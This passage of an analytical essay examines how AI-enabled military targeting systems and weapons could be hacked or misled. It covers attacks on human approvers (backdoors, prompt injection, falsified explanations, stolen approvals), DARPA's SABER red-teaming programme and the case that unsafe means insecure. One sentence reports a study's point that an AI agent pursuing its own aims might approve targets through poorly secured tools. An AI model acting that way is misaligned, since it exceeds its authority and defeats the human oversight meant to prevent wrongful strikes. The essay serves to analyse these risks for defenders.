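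BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what they did. The system also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that the likelihood of an enemy gaining lasting, undetected access justified the "very high risk" rating. According to Collins's *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), the memo also criticised a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

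The missing logs matter most for targeting, because without them investigators might not have been able to tell whether somebody had used such a system to change the position of a friendly unit or the description of a building, or who had done it. The memo did not report any such change.

Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said the company had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Chiulli's supervisor, the Army's chief information officer Leonel Garciga, said the assessment had helped the Army sort through the flaws and reduce the risks. These replies are compatible with the memo, which described a prototype at one moment. Palantir's reply also doesn't rule out an intruder getting in through another company's application.

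By August 2026, the Army had a stricter process. NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that, according to officials, each application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Scanning continues while the software is in use. During a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while staff investigated. The Army had also excluded suppliers that couldn't meet its security requirements.

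These measures address the memo's complaints about unassessed applications. The evidence that they work comes mostly from the officials who run the programme, and one successful quarantine doesn't show how many intrusions the tools would miss. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that the Army's evaluation of a January and February test listed a review of system vulnerabilities as a subject for future tests. Meanwhile, according to DefenseScoop (2026), the Army is starting to extend parts of the prototype beyond the two divisions that tested it. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032.

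### Attacks on the approver

An attacker can also target the approval of a strike. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, analyses human oversight as if it were a computer application, with logins, data flows and permissions that an attacker might exploit. It starts from four things an overseer needs: enough knowledge of the system and of the consequences of intervening, the ability to intervene, control over their own actions, and the right intentions.

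An attacker can undermine the approver's understanding of the software without altering the target they are looking at. A backdoor or prompt injection makes the software behave differently from what the approver learnt to expect. Some attacks change the explanation a model gives for its answer, so the software might cite a radar signal when it had responded to a painted roof. An attacker could also crash the program that helps interpret the AI system's behaviour, so the approver would have to delay the strike or decide with less information.

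Other attacks leave the approver well informed but unable to stop a strike. If the approver works far from the AI system, an attacker can cut the network between them so that an order to stop never arrives. An intruder with enough privileges might reverse a refusal after the approver enters it.

An attacker with a stolen password can approve a target in an officer's name, and the system's records will show that the officer did it. Ditz and colleagues point out that an AI agent with access to poorly secured tools might do the same if it pursued aims of its own. An attacker can also use older methods, bribing or threatening someone who has a valid account and permission to use it.

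Ditz and colleagues conclude that human oversight adds new points of attack. It can still be worthwhile because it also stops some wrong strikes. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 proposed strikes are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of them. Review then prevents six wrong strikes, so it does more harm than good only if attackers cause more than six through stolen or coerced approvals. But if attackers have also falsified the information that reviewers rely on, and reviewers catch only 5%, review prevents one wrong strike in every 2,000 proposals. Ditz and colleagues give no such estimates. They list plausible attacks without testing how often each would succeed, and recommend that organisations work this out for their own systems.

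### Undue trust and too little time

The person approving a strike may trust the software too much, even when nobody has interfered with them. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) by asking students to watch instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that usually alerted them to important events. These students missed 41% of the events the computer failed to flag, while students without the computer missed 3%. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although accurate instruments in front of them showed the mistake.

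Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment closer to targeting, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile and could change their answer after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Neither experiment tested trained officers using software they use every day, so the percentages can't be applied to Maven. But the results suggest that a short introductory course could leave an officer more trusting of AI than no course at all.

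Checking also takes time, and Maven's main benefit is speed. CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. This was ten times as many as was possible before Maven. The total passed 13,000 over the first 38 days. That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about one every four minutes over the 38 days.

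Those intervals don't measure how long each decision took, because many people work at once and can review some targets before a war begins. If a cell with 20 people on duty around the clock had to handle 1,000 targets in a day, it would have 480 person-hours, or about 29 minutes of one person's work per target, for every step from detection to approval. A cell with 2,000 people on duty would have 48 person-hours per target. If the smaller cell closely examined 100 targets chosen at random, a single planted target would have a 90% chance of not being among them. The Pentagon hasn't said how many people reviewed the real targets or how long they spent.

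CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, because it removes clerical work and frees analysts to think. Defense One argues that it lets targeting move faster than people can check the steps. Both could be right about different headquarters, since staff can use the time Maven saves to check targets or to strike more of them. On the first day of the war, commanders appear to have used it to strike more targets.

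### The school in Minab

On that day, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Other counts differ somewhat. No report suggests that anyone hacked the targeting system. The missiles went where the planners had sent them, but the description of the building was wrong.

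The school had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite pictures show a fence between the two by 2016, and brightly painted structures and a football field in 2018. In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official targeting database, so the database continued to list the building as a military site. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years without correcting the entry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

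Officials had later chances to catch the mistake. The targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders approved some strikes anyway to move quickly, and that this contributed directly to the attack on the school. Target vetting, in which officials reconsider the intelligence behind a target and look at new pictures, was optional under American doctrine. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers who had only the outdated information, and did not compare old and new satellite pictures, would have had little reason to doubt the target.

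Maven's role in the strike is less certain. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites officials who said some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing shows its software caused the strike. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Both accounts could be true if staff relied on the software for a check it was not meant to perform.

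Most of these details come from officials who spoke anonymously, and in October the Pentagon planned to withhold its own report until after the November elections at the earliest. But several news organisations have given consistent accounts of the old record and the unconnected tool, and anyone can check the satellite pictures. There is good evidence of how the false description survived, but weaker evidence of what individual commanders knew.

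An attacker could produce the same result as at Minab by altering one field in a record, or by stopping a correction from reaching it, and reviewers would see what they saw there. The main targeting database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual entry. According to Pentagon doctrine, it is also the national database for no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. A reviewer who checks a target against the no-strike list may therefore be comparing one part of the database with another, and an intruder with permission to edit both could make them match. No public evidence shows how well the Pentagon protects MIDB against this.

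Palantir has since developed tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might rule it out, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Some targeting experts also propose automatically comparing targets with public maps. This would have a good chance of catching a mistake like the one at Minab, because the maps don't depend on the military database. But an enemy might be able to put a false label on a public map, so it's better to have a person review a mismatch than to add or remove a target automatically.

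### When approval helps

A person can stop a false target if they have information from outside the compromised system, enough time to examine it and the power to refuse. If one of these is missing, the other two may be useless. Suppose reviewers have an independent source for 60% of targets, have time to consult it in half of those cases, and can prevent the strike in 90% of the cases where they refuse. Even if they always recognise a false target when they check, they will stop only 27% of false targets (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9). Giving them time to consult every independent source they have would raise this to 54%.

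In the Minab case, the analyst in 2019 had recent pictures and time to study them, but could not change the target list through the tool where the note was stored. The commanders in 2026 could have refused the target or ordered a new review, but they were in a hurry and working from old data.

A second reviewer adds little if they look at the same screen as the first. A new satellite picture, or a call to an analyst who has studied the site separately, adds much more, because an attacker would have to falsify that source as well. Reviewers also need to be able to refuse a strike without proving that the target is false, because an altered record may look normal and they may only be able to say that they could not confirm it.

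Approval also applies only to what the person saw when they gave it, so it does not protect against an intruder who alters the mission file afterwards.

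## How likely and how harmful a hacked weapon is

The danger from hacked weapons depends on how often attackers succeed and how much damage a compromised weapon does before someone stops it. People who are alarmed mostly point to the damage, while sceptics mostly doubt that attackers will succeed.

### One flaw in every copy

Scharre's warning in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) is based on what he calls damage potential, the harm a failing weapon could do before a person can correct it. Damage potential depends on the warhead, the speed of attack, the amount of ammunition, the weapon's range and the delay before correction. Because a software flaw in one weapon is likely to be in every identical one, Scharre says an army has to add up the damage potential of all the weapons of that type in use at once.

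He compares several weapons that could use the same sensor to find enemy radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours but can attack only once. An autonomous drone, hypothetical in 2016, might search for 8 to 24 hours and carry several missiles. If the sensor began to identify friendly radars as hostile, a HARM would rarely come across one in its short flight. A Harpy could attack one friendly radar, and the drone could keep attacking them until it ran out of missiles.

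People make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same mistake. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces can dismiss it as a trick, but a weapon can do so only if somebody has programmed it to.

Scharre's main example from war is the American Patriot air defence system, which had not been hacked. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado on 24 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. These were 2 of the system's 11 engagements. Between the two incidents, another Patriot locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the Patriot and destroyed its radar. Crews could halt the system after each mistake, and Scharre argues that a fully autonomous version might have shot down far more friendly aircraft. Nobody can test that, but similar failures did recur in different units within days.

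### The arithmetic of a compromised fleet

A simple formula gives the size of the problem:

wrong attacks = *N* × *r* × *p* × *t*

Here *N* is the number of weapons with the flaw, *r* is the number of attacks each one makes per hour, *p* is the share of attacks that go to a wrong target, and *t* is the number of hours before someone stops them. If 500 weapons each make one attack an hour, a tenth of the attacks go to a wrong target, and someone stops them after three hours, there are 500 × 1 × 0.1 × 3 = 150 attacks on wrong targets.

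This assumes that each weapon carries at least three munitions. If each weapon can attack only once, like a loitering drone, there are 50 wrong attacks, unless the army launches replacements before it discovers the problem. Each safeguard below changes only one number.

| What the safeguard reduces | Safeguard | Invented example | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N*, weapons with the flaw | Run different software on different parts of the fleet | 100 weapons share the flaw | 30 |
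| *r*, attacks per hour | Limit how often each weapon may attack | One attack every two hours | 75 |
| *p*, share misdirected | Check targets against an independent source | The check stops half of the wrong attacks | 75 |
| *t*, hours until stopped | Inspect results quickly and keep a way to recall weapons | One hour | 50 |
| Ammunition | Load fewer munitions | One per weapon | 50 |

The terms are multiplied together, so halving two of them cuts the total to a quarter. Some safeguards make a weapon less effective militarily, since one that is allowed to attack only once every two hours is slower against real targets too.

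The attacker has some control over *p* and can lower it to avoid notice. Suppose somebody has a 2% chance of recognising any one wrong attack as sabotage. On average, there will be 50 wrong attacks (1 ÷ 0.02) by the time somebody recognises one. This takes about an hour if the attacker misdirects a tenth of all attacks and about ten hours if they misdirect a hundredth, but the number of wrong attacks is the same. Lowering *p* reduces the damage only after the sabotage is recognised, while the army is trying to stop its weapons.

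### Why nobody may notice

Jan Kallberg, a researcher at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, argues in the defence news site C4ISRNET that a compromised targeting system could mislead an army for a long time. If a weapon keeps missing a target it should hit, the operators can see that something is wrong. But if the software sends weapons against things that were never targets, somebody has to inspect what they hit to discover the error. In a large war, ground forces may be unable to reach the place, so the correction could take weeks or come only after the war. Operators also rarely understand or monitor how the AI reached its answer.

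This opinion article has no measurements, but the conditions it describes are realistic. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the American military to assume that most future operations will have poor connections or none, which would delay reports of what a weapon hit. Pentagon test teams have hacked into weapons and gone unnoticed for weeks, and the false record that led to the Minab school strike went uncorrected for years.

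The delay before anyone noticed would depend on what the weapon hit. An army soon notices that it has lost its own aircraft, as happened with the Patriots. The deaths of many civilians usually become public quickly too, though the reason may not. A warhead that lands in an empty field behind enemy lines might never attract attention.

Ordinary mistakes also make a hack harder to detect. Suppose the 500 weapons already hit a wrong target in 5% of attacks, or about 25 times an hour. An attacker who causes five more of these mistakes an hour raises the total to 30, but chance alone typically moves the hourly figure up or down by about five. After ten hours, the total would be about 300 instead of 250, which is too large a difference to blame on chance. But the army would see this difference only if it had correctly identified which attacks hit wrong targets, and by then the attacker would have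 caused 50 additional mistakes.

### Blame and escalation

A hijacked weapon still carries its owner's markings and may have taken off from its owner's base. Investigators can often tell from the wreckage who built it, but finding out who controlled it is harder. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British government, examines how attacks on military AI could affect escalation, trust and attribution, and notes that there is little research on the subject.

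Incidents around the Baltic Sea show how confusing this can be. In March 2026, Ukrainian drones sent to attack Russian ports strayed into all three Baltic states within about 48 hours. One hit the chimney of an Estonian power station less than 50 kilometres from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (Military Times, 2026) reported that officials and analysts suspected Russian jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation. But some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and small navigation errors grow over such distances. At the time, it was unclear whether Russia was steering the drones into NATO countries or only protecting its ports, and Western officials called the incidents accidents.

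Ukraine says Russia is deliberately sending Ukrainian drones into NATO countries. Its foreign minister said an investigation of crashes in Latvia had confirmed Russian interference, according to Online.ua's *Russia is deliberately directing Ukrainian drones to the territory of NATO countries*. *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) covers Lithuania's account of how Moscow steers the drones. Interference is a good explanation for many of the incidents, but it is much harder to prove that Russia meant the drones to cross the border. Ukraine also has an interest in blaming Russia, because the drones were its own.

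The political damage was real either way. In May, a drone crashed near an oil storage site in Latvia, and officials avoided confirming its origin for several days. The incident set off a crisis in which the prime minister announced her resignation, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*. Russia's foreign intelligence service then claimed that Ukrainian drone troops were stationed in Latvia and that it knew the locations of the country's "decision-making centers".

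Poland and Lithuania have also warned that Russia may be collecting captured Ukrainian drones to attack a NATO country and blame Ukraine. *Свежая порция страшилок* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT, dismisses the warnings as scare stories. A drone with Ukrainian markings crashed in Moldova, and natoaktual.cz reports that it could have been a diverted drone or a captured one that Russia had reused. A state where such a drone lands has to work out whether the cause was an accident, a hijacking or a staged attack.

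Nobody went to war over these incidents. Latvia chose not to ask for formal NATO consultations, and Estonia's foreign minister called for vigilance rather than panic. But Ukraine is a friend of these countries, and it apologised. Two enemies in a crisis would have less reason to believe each other and might take an apology for a lie.

Hacking could contribute to a nuclear war even if nobody hacks a nuclear weapon. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm peace research institute, warns that AI in non-nuclear forces can shorten the time for decisions, push a leader towards acting and threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a first strike. If a hacker redirected an ordinary drone into a radar that is also used to detect nuclear missiles, the radar's owner could mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. A hacker could also falsify the missile warnings. Global Challenges Foundation (2025)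 lists cyber threats to command and control and more false alarms in early warning among the dangers, and many experts consulted for RAND (2020) feared that an enemy could subvert even a very capable AI system.

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. Scharre recounts that sunlight reflected off clouds had caused the alarm. Petrov spotted the error partly because the attack was implausible, and someone planning a false alarm would try to make the attack look plausible. There is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately caused a false alarm in a nuclear warning system.

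Speed makes such mistakes harder to stop. Scharre compares armies' automated systems to the trading programs that helped push the Dow Jones share index down almost 10% within minutes in May 2010. American prosecutors later charged a trader with manipulating the market, so someone may have exploited the programs' predictable behaviour without breaking into them. Nobody has the authority to halt a war the way stock exchanges can now halt trading when prices fall too fast.

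### The sceptical case

Sceptics can point to the history of cyber operations. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations and that most have had only tactical uses. Redirecting a weapon is particularly hard because several steps must all succeed.

An attacker has to break in and keep access until the weapon flies. If there were a 10% chance each week that an update, a new password or a replaced computer would shut the intruder out, only about 6% of intruders would still have access after six months (0.9<sup>26</sup>). An attacker who uses the access may also lose it, because the victim may investigate and close the hole. The attacker therefore has to decide whether one wrong strike is worth months of work.

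The effect is also hard to control. A change to the software may crash the drone, and a shifted search area may contain nothing that the drone accepts as a target. The intended victim may leave, or the attacker's own troops may arrive. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of gaining access, a 50% chance of keeping it until launch, a 50% chance that the altered file passes the checks and a 40% chance that the drone finds the intended victim. The plan then has a 3% chance of working. If the attacker only wants to stop the drone from flying, the first two steps may be enough, and the chance that both succeed is 15%.

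In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) studied attacks on trained models meant to hide objects from military AI. They found many of these impractical because the attacker has to know too much about the system and has no good way to deliver the attack. Older methods of hiding objects are often cheaper and work better. Making a bystander look like a target is usually even harder, so the finding also weakens the case for that threat. But it has little bearing on attacks in which an intruder edits a mission file and leaves the model alone.

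Jamming is often cheaper than hijacking, and Ukraine's response to it shows that it works well. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that drones trailing a fibre-optic cable now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20%. These drones give an enemy no radio signal to jam. An army would be unlikely to accept the nuisance of a long cable unless it were losing many drones to jamming.

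The same adaptations could eventually weaken this argument. Russian attack drones can now navigate by stored pictures of the terrain and depend less on satellite signals, according to a Ukrainian defence adviser quoted in Murdoch's *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026). As jamming stops fewer drones, an enemy has more reason to try harder attacks, such as altering the stored pictures before launch.

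An attacker with good access may also prefer to spy. Someone who can read a target list can move troops out of the way before each strike, perhaps for months, whereas changing one entry risks exposure. News.ru's *Российский оператор взломал украинский дрон* reports a Russian war correspondent's claim that a soldier broke into a Ukrainian drone and saw through its camera. Even this unverified claim is about watching the enemy rather than redirecting a weapon.

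Some analysts dispute that such attacks are too difficult. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* argues that attacking an AI system often takes less expertise and money than building one. Sulmeyer expects AI to ease the shortage of skilled people, which has been the biggest constraint on cyber operations. AI models can already break into simulated company networks, which supports his view, but an attacker would still need luck once the weapon is in the air. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, takes a middle position, arguing that military AI brings no new kind of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation.

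The sceptics have the better argument about an average day of war. In three hours, the 500 weapons in the earlier example would make 1,500 attacks, and a 5% rate of ordinary error would make 75 of them wrong. If the chance of a fleet-wide compromise in that time were 1 in 1,000, hacking would add an average of 0.15 wrong attacks. The chance would have to reach 50% for hacking to cause as many wrong attacks, on average, as ordinary error.

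However, averages are a poor guide to how much harm a hack could do on the worst day. An enemy could save its access for the start of a war and then cause 150 wrong attacks at once, in places chosen to do the most harm. A state might consider that worth years of preparation, even with a small chance of success.

### The public record

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone breaking into a weapon's software and making it attack a new target. Several events come close in different ways.

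| Event | Status | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones strayed into NATO countries in 2026 | Confirmed | That Russia sent them there on purpose, or that anyone chose what they hit |
| Pentagon testers took control of American weapons in development between 2012 and 2017 | Confirmed, in authorised tests | That they could have redirected a real attack |
| A Texas team made a small civilian drone descend with false GPS signals in 2012 | Confirmed, in a test | That this would work on a military weapon |
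| Iran captured an American RQ-170 drone with false GPS signals in 2011 | Claimed | How the aircraft came down |
| A Russian soldier broke into a Ukrainian drone's camera feed | Claimed | That it happened, or that he could have steered the drone |
| A sign on a civilian car made a drone's AI model identify it as a police car | Simulated | That it would work on a weapon in use |

The Baltic incidents are the most relevant because they involved real weapons in a war. At least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace on one night in November, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026). Such strays are a small share of the drones that Ukraine launches. By August, electronic warfare may have pushed about ten or more off course into NATO countries, without killing anyone, according to UNIAN's *Росія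 тероризує НАТО українськими дронами* (2026), which summarises an article in The Times. In one week of March, Ukraine sent about 2,500 drones towards targets around the eastern Gulf of Finland, according to Finnish military figures in Forsal's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość*. Ten strays would be 0.4% of that week's drones, and a smaller share of the whole campaign. Many more may have gone off course and crashed in Russia or the sea.

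A false position by itself usually sends a drone to an arbitrary place. The danger is greater if the drone then searches for a target. Another UNIAN article says some drones tried to attack objects in Latvia because of an error in their onboard AI, but it gives no details, so this is weak evidence. If it is true, interference sent the drones to the wrong country, where their own software picked targets.

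### What DARPA is trying to find out

In March 2025, DARPA programme manager Bastian (2025) said in the presentation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had mostly shown such attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. *SABER* concludes that the risks to AI-enabled systems on the battlefield remain largely unknown, though sceptics can cite the lack of operational demonstrations in their favour.

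SABER is a two-year programme to build an exemplary red team for military AI. The team may combine physical tricks, attacks on the trained model, computer intrusion and electronic warfare. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. The programme plans four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with a self-driving ground vehicle, nine months with a drone and a short final stage to write up the lessons.

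The red team tries to slow the ground vehicle and to make the drone fail its reconnaissance or strike missions. DARPA scores its effectiveness, *R*, with this formula:

*R* = 1 / (*θ<sub>P</sub>P* + *θ<sub>T</sub>T* + *θ<sub>C</sub>C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, and *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale. The weights *θ* (theta) add up to 1. Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 10 kilometres per hour, so *P* is 0.5. If *T* and *C* are both 0.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, *R* is about 2.2. An attack with the same *T* and *C* that slows the vehicle to 6 kilometres per hour raises *R* to about 2.9. DARPA wants the score at the end of each exercise to be 40% higher than at the start.

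This design will limit what we can learn from SABER about altered targets. The red team plans to try redirecting the drone with false data, but the main measure is the share of missions that fail, which counts a drone that crashes in a field the same as one that attacks a bystander. SABER also excludes conventional cyberattacks whose effects don't involve the AI, so changing a coordinate in a mission file would probably fall outside it. It doesn't cover language models either, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), so the results will reveal little about prompt injection in targeting support software.

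DARPA does not appear to have published any findings yet, and some of the work began only recently. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests.

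### What secrecy hides

Even when SABER has results, the public may not see the most useful ones, because Bastian's plan separates classified work from the rest. Governments have good reasons for secrecy, since a published flaw helps every enemy of an army that uses the weapon, and an attacker who announces a success loses the access that made it possible. The victim may also blame a malfunction, to avoid embarrassment or because it doesn't know what happened.

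The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only moderate evidence that hijackings are rare. Suppose each successful hijacking had a 10% chance of being publicly confirmed. After ten hijackings, there would still be a 35% chance that none had been confirmed (0.9<sup>10</sup>). After thirty, the chance would fall to about 4%. On that assumption, the lack of confirmed cases makes dozens of hijackings unlikely, but there could still have been several.

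Secrecy also makes exaggeration easier, because outsiders can rarely check a claim. Iran wanted credit for capturing an American drone, Ukraine wants its allies to blame Russia for the stray drones, and companies that sell protection benefit when people fear hacking. But wreckage is harder to hide than computer records. Both armies in Ukraine recover and study each other's drones, and journalists and neighbouring states watch where they fall, so a large campaign of hijackings there would probably have left some public evidence.

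## The argument that AI cannot be safe unless it is secure

Nobody can say how likely an attacker is to compromise a given weapon, so it is hard to show that the weapon is safe. Some safety engineers and AI researchers go further and argue that an insecure system can't be safe. Whether they are right depends on what a safety test proves and on how much harm a compromised system could do.

### From the tested drone to the one in the air

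Suppose an army sends the example drone on 3,000 test flights, each ending in one attack, and it never attacks a wrong target. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, a result this clean would occur only about 5% of the time (0.999<sup>3000</sup>). The army can therefore be fairly confident that the drone makes fewer mistakes than that under test conditions. Relying on this result in a war takes some further reasoning:

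1. The result applies to the drone that the army tested, with that software, model and target profile, and with sensors that received true signals.
2. An attacker can change any of these after the test, or plant a fault beforehand that the test is unlikely to trigger.
3. The 3,000 flights provide no information about how a changed drone behaves.
4. The army can therefore rely on the result only as far as it has evidence that nobody has changed the drone or falsified its inputs.

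The first premise is a general rule about testing. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of American workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) say that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, including its assumptions about faults and threats. The second premise holds better for some systems than others, and the evidence for it is stronger for headquarters computers than for a drone in flight. The third explains why more testing of the same kind can't solve the problem. The army would learn more about the intact drone from another 3,000 flights, but it wouldn't learn whether somebody can gain access to the mission file.

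The conclusion mentions inputs as well as the drone itself because an attacker doesn't always have to break in. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 kinds of deliberate attack on trained models. Seven of them, including data poisoning and placing misleading objects in front of a camera, involve no unauthorized access.

Designers can also protect the wrong part. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes prepaid electricity meters that customers topped up with encoded tokens. One system protected the amount of money on the token but not the price per unit, so people could make tokens that set the price at a fraction of a cent and kept a meter running almost forever. An army that checked the drone's model file but not its target profile would make the same kind of mistake.

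Measures that work against accidents may be useless against an attacker. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, give the example of a checksum, a short number calculated from a message. If noise corrupts the message, the checksum no longer matches and the receiver notices. But someone who alters the message on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match. To detect that, the receiver needs the message to carry a tag that depends on a secret key, like the tag on the drone's command link.

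The argument also depends on what "safe" means. Lin and colleagues define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as resisting intentional attacks. On a strict reading, a hijacked drone that hits a bus would be only a security failure, though Lin and colleagues count a hijacked car's crash as a safety failure. Leveson (2020), a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that people choose their definitions, and the useful question is which ones help to prevent losses. A definition of safety that excludes harm to the people on the bus doesn't seem useful for judging a weapon.

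### How safety engineers came to include attackers

The slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe" comes from Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*. Engineers had long treated safety (preventing a system from harming its surroundings) as separate from security (protecting the system from outside threats), with different standards and regulators for each. Bloomfield and colleagues argued that this separation no longer worked, because safety systems now ran on ordinary commercial hardware and software and were often connected to outside networks despite their supposed isolation.

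To show what would have to change, they took a simple safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim was that the device works properly in use. To support this, the maker has to show that the device was sound when the hospital bought it, that it is configured correctly, that users know how to operate it and that it will cope with future events. The evidence that the device was sound comes from tests of one example, so the case must also include a claim that the supply chain delivers an equivalent device.

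The argument about the drone applies to that claim about equivalence. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that equivalence can be hard to prove when a digital system has undergone "small" changes, and they consider this particularly important for security. A drone with one altered digit in its mission file looks the same as the tested drone and runs the same software, but it isn't equivalent.

Attackers change how likely the pump's hazards are, because someone may now be trying to cause them. The hazards themselves are the same, since the patient could always receive an overdose. The safety case needs to state explicitly who might attack and with what resources. It also has to account for leaks of design details that could help an attacker, and for attackers becoming more capable over the device's life, which may force the maker to replace it sooner. Even the test evidence may be unreliable, because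 an attacker could compromise a testing tool to hide a fault.

The pump example shows how much of a safety case depends on security, but as an illustration it can't show how often attacks cause accidents. Still, the idea has become official advice in Britain. *Security-informed safety*, guidance from the National Protective Security Authority, repeats the slogan and calls a safety case that ignores security "incomplete and unconvincing". Practice has been slower to change. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), by a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network, found that engineers still had little guidance on how to build an argument that combines safety and security.

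In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) started from the loss and asked what in the system's structure had allowed it to become vulnerable, rather than treating the attacker as the cause. Their method for doing this is called STPA-Sec. Suppose the example drone hits a friendly lorry because the drone's computed position is wrong. A faulty motion sensor or a spoofer could have caused the error, but in both cases the drone lacked an effective check on its position. Engineers can add that check without knowing who might attack or why.

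The approach has the advantage of focusing on the system, which designers can control, rather than on their enemies. However, an attacker's intent still matters when designers judge whether a check is good enough. A position check that catches nearly all random sensor faults may miss a spoofer who knows its limits and moves the false position slowly enough to stay within them. Leveson also warns against confusing safety or security with reliability. A drone that carries out an altered mission file perfectly every time is reliable, but it is neither safe nor secure.

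### Strong and weak claims in AI research

AI researchers took up the same idea a few years later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper, concentrated on accidents and treated security as a separate but closely related field, as Lin and colleagues recount. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) later included cybersecurity in their research plan for safety, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They reasoned that trained models run alongside ordinary software, so an attacker could use a flaw in that software to take control of an autonomous system.

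Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that cybersecurity risks *can* make such systems unsafe. microkerneldude's 2020 blog post *no safety without cyber security* goes further, arguing that safety requires a secure operating system, the basic software that keeps programs apart. An attacker who controls the operating system can get round the barriers between a harmless program and a critical one. University of York guidance on autonomous systems gives an example of what this could do. Someone who sent false data to the program that sets a vehicle's speed could make the vehicle hit obstacles that its laser scanner had correctly detected.

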